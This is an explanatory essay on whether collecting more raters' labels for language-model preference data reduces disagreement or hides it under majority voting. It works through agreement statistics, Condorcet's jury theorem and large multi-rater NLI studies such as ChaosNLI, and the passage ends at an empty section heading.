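# Does adding more raters reduce disagreement in preference data, or hide it?

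## What is preference data, and what can "more raters" mean?

Preference data are records of which of two answers a person judged better. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these records and use them to shape how a model answers. According to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), a record contains at least a prompt, two answers and which answer the person chose. The person who chooses is the rater (many papers write "annotator" or "labeler"), the prompt with its two answers is the item, and the recorded choice is the label.

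Raters often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the people OpenAI hired to compare answers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Two people picking at random between two answers would agree half the time. An obvious remedy is to ask more people, but the effect of doing so is unclear. People might come to agree more. The average of their judgments might become more precise while they disagree as much as before. Or someone might drop the dissenting labels when combining the votes, making the data look more unanimous than the raters were.

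### From one comparison to a trained model

Most developers have used preference data through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect preference data and use it to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model to write answers that score higher.

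*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an item from MultiPref, a public preference dataset. The prompt is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer works through a list of factors in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. A rater reads both and picks, say, the short one.

That choice now has to become a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

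P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The formula assumes that each answer has a positive strength, and that A's chance of winning is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r) gives the expression above. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer doesn't change the probabilities. A gap of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

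Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. Suppose four people judge the necklace item and three prefer the short answer. Taken alone, those votes fit best with a gap of about 1.1, which corresponds to 75%. If only one person votes, and prefers the short answer, a larger gap always fits better. Only the labels on similar items and the habit of stopping training early limit the gap.

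The formula can account for a split vote, but only as noise. It gives each answer a single strength, and Lambert describes raters' choices as a noisy reflection of that strength. The best-fitting gap in strength is zero if half the raters strongly prefer the short answer and half strongly prefer the long one, but it is also zero if nobody has much of a preference.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model rather than a person scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts without human labels, so whatever their reward model had learned from the earlier disagreements affected the scores on all of them. Some later methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, but they need the same kind of data.

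Developers now also train models on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Preference data remain useful where a program can't, such as in judging tone, length, or whether a story is good. People are likely to differ on these judgments.

### Three ways to add raters

People use "more raters" loosely to mean an increase in any of three quantities: the number of labels per item (K), the number of items (N), and the size and variety of the rater pool, the whole group from which raters come. For example, a developer with a budget for 12,000 labels could collect one label on each of 12,000 items, four on each of 3,000, or ten on each of 1,200, and could use 40 raters or 4,000 under any of these plans.

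More labels per item show how raters split on that item. Ten labels on the necklace question might come out 6–4. More items give the reward model a wider range of prompts to learn from. A larger or more varied pool of raters changes whose judgments enter the data, which can raise or lower agreement depending on who joins.

Adding items with one label each doesn't reveal disagreement on any of them, because disagreement can only appear when an item has at least two labels. Suppose everyone would choose the short answer on one item, but only six in ten people would on another. If the single rater chooses the short answer both times, the two records are identical.

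Researchers can measure an overall agreement rate by having several people judge a sample of items, but the rate gives little indication of how disagreement is distributed across those items. Ignoring ties, a 73% agreement rate could mean that every item split raters about 84 to 16, or that raters were unanimous on 46% of items and evenly divided on the other 54%. Data with only one label per item is consistent with either pattern. A small amount of dissent spread evenly across items might be mostly carelessness, while a large block of evenly divided items looks more like people wanting different things.

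Taken together, labels on many items do carry some information about disagreement. If raters choose the shorter answer in 60% of many similar items, a reward model can learn a gap in scores that corresponds to 60%. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models trained on their helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that the predicted chances matched how often answers won. But the prediction for any one item is inferred from similar items, and it cannot show whether the same 40% of people dissent every time or different people do.

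Developers often collect only one label per comparison, mostly to save money. Ouyang and colleagues give cost as the reason that a single contractor labelled most of their comparisons, and they concede that repeated labels could have helped find the areas where contractors disagreed. Reward models can also stay fairly accurate when many labels are wrong. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random in four public datasets, the reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. This is a fair argument for buying more items if the worry is random error. It is a weaker argument if the worry is a minority with consistent preferences, because a model can learn a pattern from those preferences but not from random flips. The flips also moved the models' predicted probabilities toward 50%, a loss that the accuracy figures did not capture.

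### How many labels public datasets keep

The best-known early project is InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues), which used about 40 contractors. Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and the researchers split the ranking into pairs, so nine answers yielded 36 comparisons, all from one person in one sitting. (In the paper, K is the number of answers, not raters.) Comparisons from the same ranking were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted within a single pass when the researchers shuffled them in as separate data points.

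Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, from the same year, have one label per comparison, largely because of how they were collected. A crowdworker chatted with the model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and picked one to continue with, so no one else judged the pair. Crowdworkers could also record how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues discarded the choices with the weakest preference and treated the rest as equal, which removed many close calls before training. When the researchers later judged a sample of about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

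Researchers still think of one label per pair as the default. MultiPref has four labels on every pair, two from people with a relevant graduate degree and two from ordinary crowdworkers, but *ResponseRank* (2025) drew one of the four at random for its experiments to imitate typical data collection. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed the actual split of votes, and had to discard most comparisons in one of its source datasets because only one person had judged them.

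Newer datasets often collect more labels per item but don't always keep them all. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia in which three to five raters score each item from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team keeps the three labels that are closest together and rounds their average, but removes the item if even those three are too far apart. If five raters give 1, 1, 2, −2 and −3, the final preference is 1, "slightly better" for the second response, and the two raters who preferred the first have no influence on it.

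Other researchers have instead published every rater's label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset with three to five raters per item. Both had previously been available only in combined form. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The paper calls it the first preference dataset with several raters on the same prompt, which overlooks MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but ten labels is a real increase over four. The researchers also asked the model for deliberately varied answers. Adding raters can't reveal disagreement over an option they aren't shown, and with ordinary sampling, only about 15% of the four-answer sets in their tests included an answer that leaned toward traditional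 values.

The table also includes PRISM, a 2024 dataset with a deliberately diverse pool of raters and one rater per prompt. The size of the pool and the number of labels per item vary independently. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, had by far the most raters, but no item was labeled by more than five of them.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Labels per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | from 33,000 prompts | about 40 | mostly 1 |
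| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless | 169,352 | 115 | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 |
| MultiPref | about 10,000 | 227 | 4 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | over 6,400 | 3–5 collected, 3 used |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Some raters are language models. GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used datasets from 2023. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, has at least five language models judge each pair and combines their verdicts into one overall score per answer.

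### From one correct label to human label variation

A split vote, such as 3–1, can have several causes, and the count alone doesn't show which. A rater may have clicked the wrong button or missed a mistake in a fluent answer. The task may be unclear. For example, when two models were told to pretend to be a database server, one described itself as a server and the other printed a command prompt, and both are sensible readings of the instruction. Raters may also differ in taste, as with the long and short necklace answers, or in values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one answer rejects the idea and the other offers suggestions.

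Researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle text, long assumed that each item had one correct "gold" label and that any disagreement meant somebody had got it wrong. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) describes two common ways of handling disagreement: aggregation, which turns several labels into one by a rule such as majority vote, and filtering, which removes the items that raters disagree about. Both are sensible for judging whether a photograph contains a bird, but harder to defend for judging whether a comment is toxic.

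Some researchers in the 2000s studied patterns of disagreement, though largely to steer their systems away from hard cases. In 2015 Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty went further and argued that disagreement is itself a signal. Their "Crowd Truth" framework, as summarised in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025), keeps the distribution of labels on an item instead of a single winning label. In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data on whether one sentence follows from another, a task that many had taken to be objective.

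Plank proposed "human label variation" as a common name for plausible differences between labels on the same item, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. She preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be valid. She also urged researchers to release each rater's labels. Around the same time, a movement called perspectivism took a similar position, treating multiple labels as a sample of the views in a population. Datasets that include every rater's labels on this principle are called perspectivist.

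The definition is hard to apply. Gruber and colleagues point out that error and real variation can occur on the same item, and that the usual way of separating them is circular. Researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is real.

Preference data came late to this debate. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, observe that major public preference datasets still have either one rater per item or one consensus label. They argue that developers should preserve variation because it expresses plural values, and not just because it improves models. That is a moral claim, which measuring agreement can't settle. They also make a more modest practical proposal, that developers keep the dissenting ratings even when the majority decides the label. One can accept this proposal without accepting the moral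 claim.

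## What does adding raters change in the statistics?

Suppose a developer keeps every rater's label, as Xu and colleagues recommend, and can afford to collect more labels per item. On one item, 60% of the rater pool would choose answer A and 40% would choose answer B. Assume that all the raters read both answers carefully, report what they really think and never change their minds. If the developer picks K raters at random, whether a larger K "reduces disagreement" on this item depends on which statistic the developer uses to measure disagreement.

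### A pool that splits 60 to 40

Write p for the share of the pool that prefers A, here 0.6. Two randomly chosen raters disagree if one picks A and the other picks B. The chance that the first picks A and the second picks B is p(1−p), and the reverse is equally likely, so:

P(two raters disagree) = 2p(1−p) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

This formula does not include K. Adding raters creates more pairs, but each pair is as likely to disagree as before. Five raters form ten pairs. A 3–2 vote produces six disagreeing pairs, a 4–1 vote four, and a unanimous vote none. Weighted by how often each vote occurs, the average is 4.8 disagreeing pairs in ten, or 48%. A hundred raters form 4,950 pairs, of which 2,376 disagree on average, also 48%.

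What does shrink is the uncertainty about p. The share of the K labels that favor A is an estimate of p, and its standard error (roughly, how far such an estimate typically lands from the truth) is:

standard error = sqrt(p(1−p)/K)

For p = 0.6, the standard error is 0.22 with five raters and 0.05 with a hundred. With five labels, B can easily look like the favorite. A hundred labels will usually put A's share between 50% and 70%. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, halving it takes four times as many raters.

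People often confuse the spread of a set of judgments with the precision of their average. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, explains the difference with an imagined study of 36 people whose mean blood sugar is 106. The standard deviation, which measures how much people differ, is 30, so about 95% of people fall between 46 and 166. The standard error of the mean is 30 divided by the square root of 36, or 5, so the true mean probably lies between 96 and 116. Testing 3,600 people would cut the standard error to 0.5, but people's blood sugar would vary just as much. Habibzadeh complains that many authors report the standard error to make their data look less variable. Preference data can be misread in the same way. If a report says "60% preferred A, give or take 5 points", the 5 points measure the uncertainty in the percentage, not how much raters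 disagree, but readers may take the small margin as a sign of near-consensus.

The third number is the majority label, which is A whenever more than half of the K raters pick A. The chance of that rises with K. The table gives this chance for the 60/40 item, along with the chance that two separate panels of K raters would reach the same majority label.

| Labels per item (K) | Two raters disagree | Standard error of A's share | Majority label is A | Two panels give the same label |
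|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 101 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

If 40% of people prefer B to A, about 40 of 101 raters will choose B, and the majority label will almost certainly be A. Adding raters doesn't change anyone's preference, but the label doesn't show that 40% chose B.

A majority vote of many raters hides this minority more thoroughly than a single rater does. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 items that all split 60/40 in favor of the short answer. With one label each, about 400 records will favor the long answer, which is roughly the minority's true share, though the labels don't show which items raters disagree on. With a majority vote of 101 raters on each item, only about 20 records will favor the long answer. The developer has paid for 101 times as many labels, and the dataset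 looks far more unanimous. The voting rule causes this, since the same 101,000 labels, kept separately, would show the split on every item to within about 5 points.

More raters can also reveal disagreement that already exists in the pool but that a smaller sample can miss. If 90% of the pool prefers A on some item, three raters will be unanimous 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but ten will be unanimous only 35% of the time.

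So as K rises, agreement falls if a developer defines it as unanimity, stays the same if it is the chance that two raters match, and improves if it is the chance that the majority label would come out the same again. All three results could come from the same people and the same items. The choice of definition matters, for example, to a team that keeps only unanimous items. If every item splits 90/10, that team would keep 73% of its data with three raters per item and 35% with ten, and might conclude that its new raters were worse.

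### Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers rarely report raters' raw agreement rate, because some agreement happens by luck. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) describes two people who decide whether a picture contains a guitar without looking at it. If each rolls a die and answers "yes" only on a six, they agree 72% of the time, because both usually answer "no".

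Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 when two raters always match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. In preference data the order of the two answers is usually arbitrary, so chance agreement is about 50%. The 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors therefore corresponds to a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.46. When raters split 60/40 on an item, two of them match 52% of the time, so a dataset of only such items would have a kappa of 0.04.

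Kappa can be higher when two raters have opposite leanings, even if they agree no more often. It estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, and opposite leanings lower that estimate. Suppose two people judge 100 items and match on 60. If both choose the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.20. If one chooses the first answer 70 times and the other 30 times, chance agreement drops to 42% and kappa rises to 0.31, though they still match on 60 items and now differ systematically. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object to kappa for this reason, and because it handles only two raters.

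They recommend Krippendorff's alpha, which Klaus Krippendorff, one of the two, had developed from 1970 onward. Alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average disagreement between pairs of labels on the same item. Expected disagreement is the same average over pairs drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of item. In the example of the two raters with opposite leanings, alpha is 0.20 either way. Alpha also allows missing labels and any number of raters, which suits preference datasets where each person judges a small fraction of the items.

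Alpha can also count small disagreements less than large ones. In Hayes and Krippendorff's worked example, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Most of the raters who differed were only one step apart. Alpha was 0.76 when it took the order of the scale into account and 0.48 when it treated all mismatches equally. On a seven-point preference scale like Nvidia's, this choice could decide whether a dataset looks reliable, so an alpha means little unless the researchers report how they weighted mismatches.

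Hayes and Krippendorff insist that a measure of agreement should not depend on the number of raters. Alpha meets this requirement because it averages over pairs, and as the 60/40 example showed, adding raters doesn't change how often two of them agree on average. They add that this refutes the common belief that reliability is harder to achieve with more people. Unanimity does get harder with more people, which may be where the belief comes from. Extra labels do make an estimate of alpha more precise. In the newspaper example, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81, and more data would narrow that range without pushing alpha toward 1.

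None of these coefficients shows why raters differ. According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), alpha is 0 when raters can't tell the items apart or assign labels at random. But it would also be 0 if raters split evenly on every item, with half consistently favoring brevity and half consistently favoring detail. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that agreement coefficients make sense when raters are supposed to converge on a standard, such as a company's policy or a fact about the world, but not when the aim is to find out what a population prefers. In that case, a low alpha may simply mean that the population's preferences differ. That seems right, but a developer still needs a way to catch raters who click at random, and alpha alone can't do that.

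### Reliable averages from raters who disagree

When labels are scores rather than choices, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Scores vary partly because some items are better than others, and partly because raters make mistakes, differ in how harsh they are, and have different tastes. The ICC for a single rater, written ICC(1), is the proportion of the total variance that comes from differences between items. An ICC(1) of 0.3 means that 30% of the variance comes from those differences and 70% from everything else.

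Now average K raters' scores for each item. The differences between items stay the same size, but the variance from everything else shrinks to a Kth of what it was, as long as the raters are independent. With K = 5, the 0.7 becomes 0.14, and the items account for 0.3/(0.3 + 0.14) = 68% of the variance in the averages. With K = 20 the 0.7 becomes 0.035 and the items' proportion rises to 90%. In general:

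ICC(K) = K·ICC(1) / (1 + (K−1)·ICC(1))

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it is longer. Here, adding raters is equivalent to lengthening the test. ICC(K) is roughly the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate panels of K raters.

If ICC(1) is above zero, adding enough raters can bring the reliability of the vote share to any target below 1. Suppose raters favor the first answer 60/40 on half the items and the second answer 60/40 on the other half. Scoring each vote as 0 or 1 gives an ICC(1) of 0.04. The reliability of the vote share is 0.17 with five raters, 0.81 with 101, and 0.90 with 216. A developer with 101 raters could truthfully report a reliability of 0.81, even though two raters agree only 52% of the time.

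In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The ICC was 0.31 for a single rater, which most researchers would call poor, and 0.99 for the group's average. Both figures are correct, because the average hardly depends on which people from that population take part, even though any two of them may give quite different ratings.

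Statisticians usually model a score as the sum of a baseline, an effect of the item, a fixed leaning of the rater and random noise, with no separate term for the rater's values. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog points out that this treats raters' leanings as additive, so someone who finds jokes funny finds all of them a bit funnier. A leaning of that kind cancels out when a rater compares two answers, because it shifts both scores equally. But a preference for short answers affects the comparison, because it favors whichever answer is shorter. The model can only count that preference as noise, so averaging across raters shrinks it along with the misclicks.

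There are several versions of the ICC, which differ in their assumptions about raters. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* describes one that assumes raters have no systematic bias, one that treats them as a random sample from a larger population, and one that treats them as the only raters of interest. A company that hires 40 contractors to learn what its users want needs the random-sample version. The contractors also need to be roughly a random sample of its users, and no coefficient can show whether they are.

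Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested how well the theory predicts what happens when labeling is repeated. They used WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs. Originally, 13 people scored every pair from 1 to 10 for similarity of meaning, and researchers who use the dataset work only with the average. Wong and Paritosh collected 13 new scores per pair through Amazon's crowdsourcing service, then repeated the collection. They took one score per pair at random from each round and measured agreement between the two rounds with Krippendorff's alpha, then did the same with averages of two scores, three scores and so on.

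Alpha was 0.574 with one rater per round and 0.940 with thirteen. From 0.574, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.946 for thirteen raters, which is very close. The formula also matched the whole curve well when the researchers gave it only two scores per pair. They calculated almost the same values for the original dataset, 0.590 for one rater and 0.950 for the average of thirteen.

Wong and Paritosh call the reliability of the combined label "k-rater reliability". They argue that researchers who publish averaged ratings but report only how well individual raters agreed understate the reliability of their data. They hope that reporting the higher figure would reduce the stigma around datasets on subjective matters such as emotion or toxicity, where individual agreement is usually low. They acknowledge that some readers will be uneasy about raising a reliability score by collecting more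 ratings instead of, say, writing better instructions. Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both figures, since single-rater reliability describes the labeling process and k-rater reliability describes the combined data that people use.

This is good advice for preference data, where the gap between the two figures may be the most useful part. A single-rater reliability of 0.3 and a 20-rater reliability of 0.9 mean that the average is reliable but individual raters differ a great deal. Hayes and Krippendorff make a similar distinction about Cronbach's alpha, a statistic psychologists often use for questionnaires. They consider it suitable for judging an average across raters, but not for measuring whether raters agree.

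The Spearman–Brown formula applies to averages, however, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no labels, the usual case with preference pairs. A developer can still have two separate panels label a sample of items and measure how often their majority labels match, or approximate this by resampling the labels already collected. On WordSim, resampling gave 0.943, close to the 0.940 from the real replication. The technique generally needs about 20 ratings per item. Thirteen were enough for WordSim because it has so many items, but most preference datasets have between one and five.

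### Condorcet's jury theorem

A majority label can hardly ever change from one panel to the next and still be wrong. The best-known argument that larger groups are more likely to be right is a result the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, p is greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then, for groups with an odd number of voters, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its probability of being right approaches one as the group grows.

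To see why, suppose two raters join a panel of five. They can change the result only if the panel was split 3–2 and both of them side with the losing answer. Let A be correct and p be 0.6. The chance that A was behind by one vote and both new raters choose it is 0.230 × 0.36, or 8.3%. The chance that A was ahead by one vote and both choose B is 0.346 × 0.16, or 5.5%. The new raters therefore correct a wrong majority more often than they overturn a right one, and the majority's chance of being right rises from 68% to 71%. Each further pair raises it again for the same reason.

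If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, the majority vote is for A with probability 0.68 with five raters, 0.85 with 25 and 0.98 with 101. In Condorcet's setting, the 40% who choose B are mistaken, and adding raters makes the vote more likely to correct their mistake. If B is simply what those people want, the same vote discards accurate information about them. The labels would be identical in both cases.

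The theorem depends on three assumptions, two of which may not hold even for questions of fact. One is that raters do better than chance. Raters who do so on most items may still do worse than chance on a few, such as when one answer contains a well-hidden error in confident prose. If only 40% of raters notice the error, a panel of five gets the item right 32% of the time and a panel of 101 gets it right 2% of the time. The encyclopedia describes a more realistic version of the theorem that allows for misleading cases. In that version, larger groups are still more accurate overall, but only up to a limit. If one item in five is misleading, that limit is 80%, however many raters are added.

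Another assumption is that raters' errors are independent. Raters who never talk to each other can still make errors for the same reason. The encyclopedia lists shared evidence, concepts and even heat or noise in the room as possible causes. All the raters of a preference item read the same two answers and the same instructions. When raters also resemble one another, their votes can carry much less information than the same number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

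The theorem's remaining assumption, that a correct answer exists, may fail for matters of value. According to the encyclopedia, judgments of taste may just express desires, with no fact to be right or wrong about, and philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers. If there is no correct answer to whether a reply should be long or short, the theorem doesn't apply, because no rater can be better than chance at finding the answer and raters have no errors that could be independent.

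The theorem does apply if the correct answer is defined as whatever most of the population prefers, because a randomly chosen person then picks it more than half the time, and random sampling makes the raters' choices independent. But the result is then only that a bigger sample is more likely to identify the more popular answer. This gives no reason to think that people who prefer the other answer are mistaken, or that a model should ignore them.

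The encyclopedia discusses a subtler defense of majority voting, in which each voter judges what is best for themselves and the majority thereby finds what is best for most people. But this ignores how much is at stake for each person. Suppose A would make 60 people better off by one unit each and 40 people worse off by three. The majority will choose A, and the group will lose 60 units overall. Adding voters makes that outcome more certain. Unlike a plain vote, preference data with a scale for strength of preference could in principle catch this.

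Coyne's paper distinguishes three roles for raters, as a way to decide what a vote is for. Raters may stand in for the developer, applying the developer's standards to more cases than the developer has time for. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the people a system affects. When raters stand in for the developer, disagreement is mostly noise and a single combined label is usually fine. The same goes for evidence about a fact, where Condorcet's reasoning can justify a majority vote. When the question is what a community thinks, Coyne recommends keeping the percentage, because the raters are there to show how opinion divides.

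The case of authority is harder. Majority rule is familiar, and people who lose a vote often accept the result. Coyne observes that they have more reason to accept it when there are many votes on different issues, because those who lose one may win another. A developer therefore has reason to care about who the dissenters are as well as how many there are. When the outvoted 40% changes from item to item, everyone gets their way on most items, but if the same 40% is outvoted every time, they never do.

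Many preference items mix these cases. Two answers to a medical question may differ in whether they give the right dose and in whether they sound brisk or warm, but a rater has to judge both with a single choice. Coyne mainly recommends splitting such judgments into separate questions and treating each according to its kind. A majority vote among independent, competent raters is a sensible way to establish which answer gives the right dose. If people split 60 to 40 on tone, the developer would do better to record that split.

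## When dozens of people label the same item, does the disagreement go away, and how many are enough to see it?

The 60/40 example assumed that raters judge carefully and never change their minds. If real disagreement came mostly from slips, nearly all of the dozens of labels on one item should give the same answer. Some of the largest tests of this come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), such as whether "Tony caused the bending" follows from "Tony bent the rod". Lasting disagreement is more surprising here than over the style of a chatbot's reply.

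### Fifty raters per sentence pair

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed each pair to 50 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing service. Raters used a slider that ran from definitely false on the left to definitely true on the right, with the middle meaning that the hypothesis could be either. If the premise says only that a woman is on a beach, the slider belongs in the middle for "The woman has brown hair".

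To clean the data, the researchers then removed 14 raters whose answers correlated unusually poorly with other people's and 37 who had given too few usable answers, and they dropped any pair left with fewer than 15 labels. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 labels each. They also rescaled each person's answers so that someone who favored the ends of the slider would not look like a dissenter. Removing people for disagreeing with the others may have excluded a few sincere dissenters, so the cleaning probably made the raters look more united, if anything.

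If a pair has one true answer and people miss it by random amounts, their slider positions should form a bell curve centered on that answer. A hard pair would have a wider curve, but still with one peak. If two groups read the pair differently, the curve should have two peaks.

To tell these cases apart, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten labels from each pair and fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of bell curves to the rest. The mixture could use as many curves as the data supported, including just one. They calculated how probable each model made the ten held-out labels and averaged the results over ten random splits. Setting labels aside is important because a mixture can always be adjusted to match the labels used to fit it. A second hump that came from a few stray clicks would be unlikely to help predict ten more labels.

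For most pairs, the mixture settled on one curve and the two models did equally well. For 20% of pairs, a second curve carried more than a fifth of the weight. Pairs rarely had more than two sizable groups. When the mixture used extra curves, it often predicted the unseen labels better than the single curve did, and almost never worse. Raters divided, for example, over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful, and over whether someone who "confessed that" a thing happened must be telling the truth. On a pair like this, the average can fall between the two groups, at a point on the slider that few people chose.

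The 20% figure could be too low or too high as an estimate of real disagreement. A single wide curve can contain genuine differences of opinion, so raters may also have disagreed on some of the other 80% of pairs. The test makes random slips an unlikely explanation for the second group, but it can't rule out shared mistakes. If many raters misread the instructions in the same way, they would also form a second group, and the ten unseen labels would include the same misreading.

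### A hundred labels per item

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels on each of 4,645 items from three existing datasets and named the result ChaosNLI. The 1,514 items from SNLI use photo captions as premises, and the 1,599 from MNLI use a wider range of texts. For both, raters chose whether a hypothesis was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the premise. The 1,532 items from αNLI are closer in form to preference data. Raters saw the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained how the beginning led to the end.

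The majority label among the 100 new raters differed from the original label on 10.6% of the αNLI items, 25.0% of the SNLI items and 31.8% of the MNLI items. The SNLI and MNLI figures are high partly because Nie and colleagues chose items from those datasets on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. The changed items make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full SNLI and MNLI sets, respectively. For αNLI they used the whole development set, but each original label there came from one rater.

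The extra labels removed most of the apparent disagreement on one SNLI item and confirmed it on another. In the first, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. In the second, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. On both items, three of the original five raters said that the hypothesis followed from the premise, and two said that it might or might not be true. Of the 100 new raters, 93 said that the woman might or might not be listening to music, but they split exactly 50–50 on the parachute item.

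Nie and colleagues also checked whether different raters would split the same way. They took 200 items from each part and collected another 100 labels on each from raters who had not worked on the first round. The two panels of 100 chose the same majority label on 97% of the αNLI items, 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. The original labels, from one or five raters, matched the second panel on only 89%, 78% and 66%. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the two panels' splits were 0.04 to 0.07 apart, while the predictions of the best language models of the time were 0.21 to 0.31 from the raters' splits. The majority label still changed on about one MNLI item in seven, as one would expect where opinion is almost evenly divided.

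Carelessness is unlikely to explain the large splits, because the researchers screened raters throughout. They built a set of easy items on which more than 95% of 50 raters had agreed. Newcomers had to answer five of these correctly before they could start, and about 40% of those who tried the SNLI and MNLI test failed, compared with 7% for αNLI. Those who passed then practiced on ten to twelve more easy items with feedback, and had to get at least 75% right. After that, about one item in ten was an easy one with a known answer, and raters lost access to the work if their accuracy on these fell below 75% or if they missed four in a row. Practice and monitoring removed another 14% of SNLI and MNLI raters.

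Even so, the average accuracy of the remaining raters on the easy items leveled off at about 92%. This gives a rough idea of how many dissenting labels can come from slips. Slips could explain all seven people who thought the woman with headphones must be listening to music, but not all of the 50 who took either side on the parachute.

The same slip rate weakens one of the paper's more striking results. In a pilot, the researchers collected 50 new labels on each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original raters had agreed. The items' average entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and rises as labels spread out, was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. With two labels, those values correspond to splits of roughly 94–6 and 76–24. Agreement among five raters therefore does not guarantee agreement among 50, but if most of the pilot items split about 94–6, slips alone could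 explain the disagreement. The average doesn't show whether a few of the items were much more divided.

The αNLI part gives a better idea of how common real splits are in ordinary data, because the researchers did not select its items for disagreement. Most of these items were either nearly unanimous or heavily divided.

It is still hard to predict which items will divide people. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested whether logical words such as "not", "every" and "most" explain the disagreement, using all 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI. Raters disagreed slightly more about hypotheses with these words, though errors in the software that identified the words could affect that difference. Logical structure explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement between items. Choi stresses that this applies only to items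 on which earlier raters had already split. But it suggests that a developer can't find the contested items just by looking for tricky wording, and has to ask several people about each item.

### Giving raters more information

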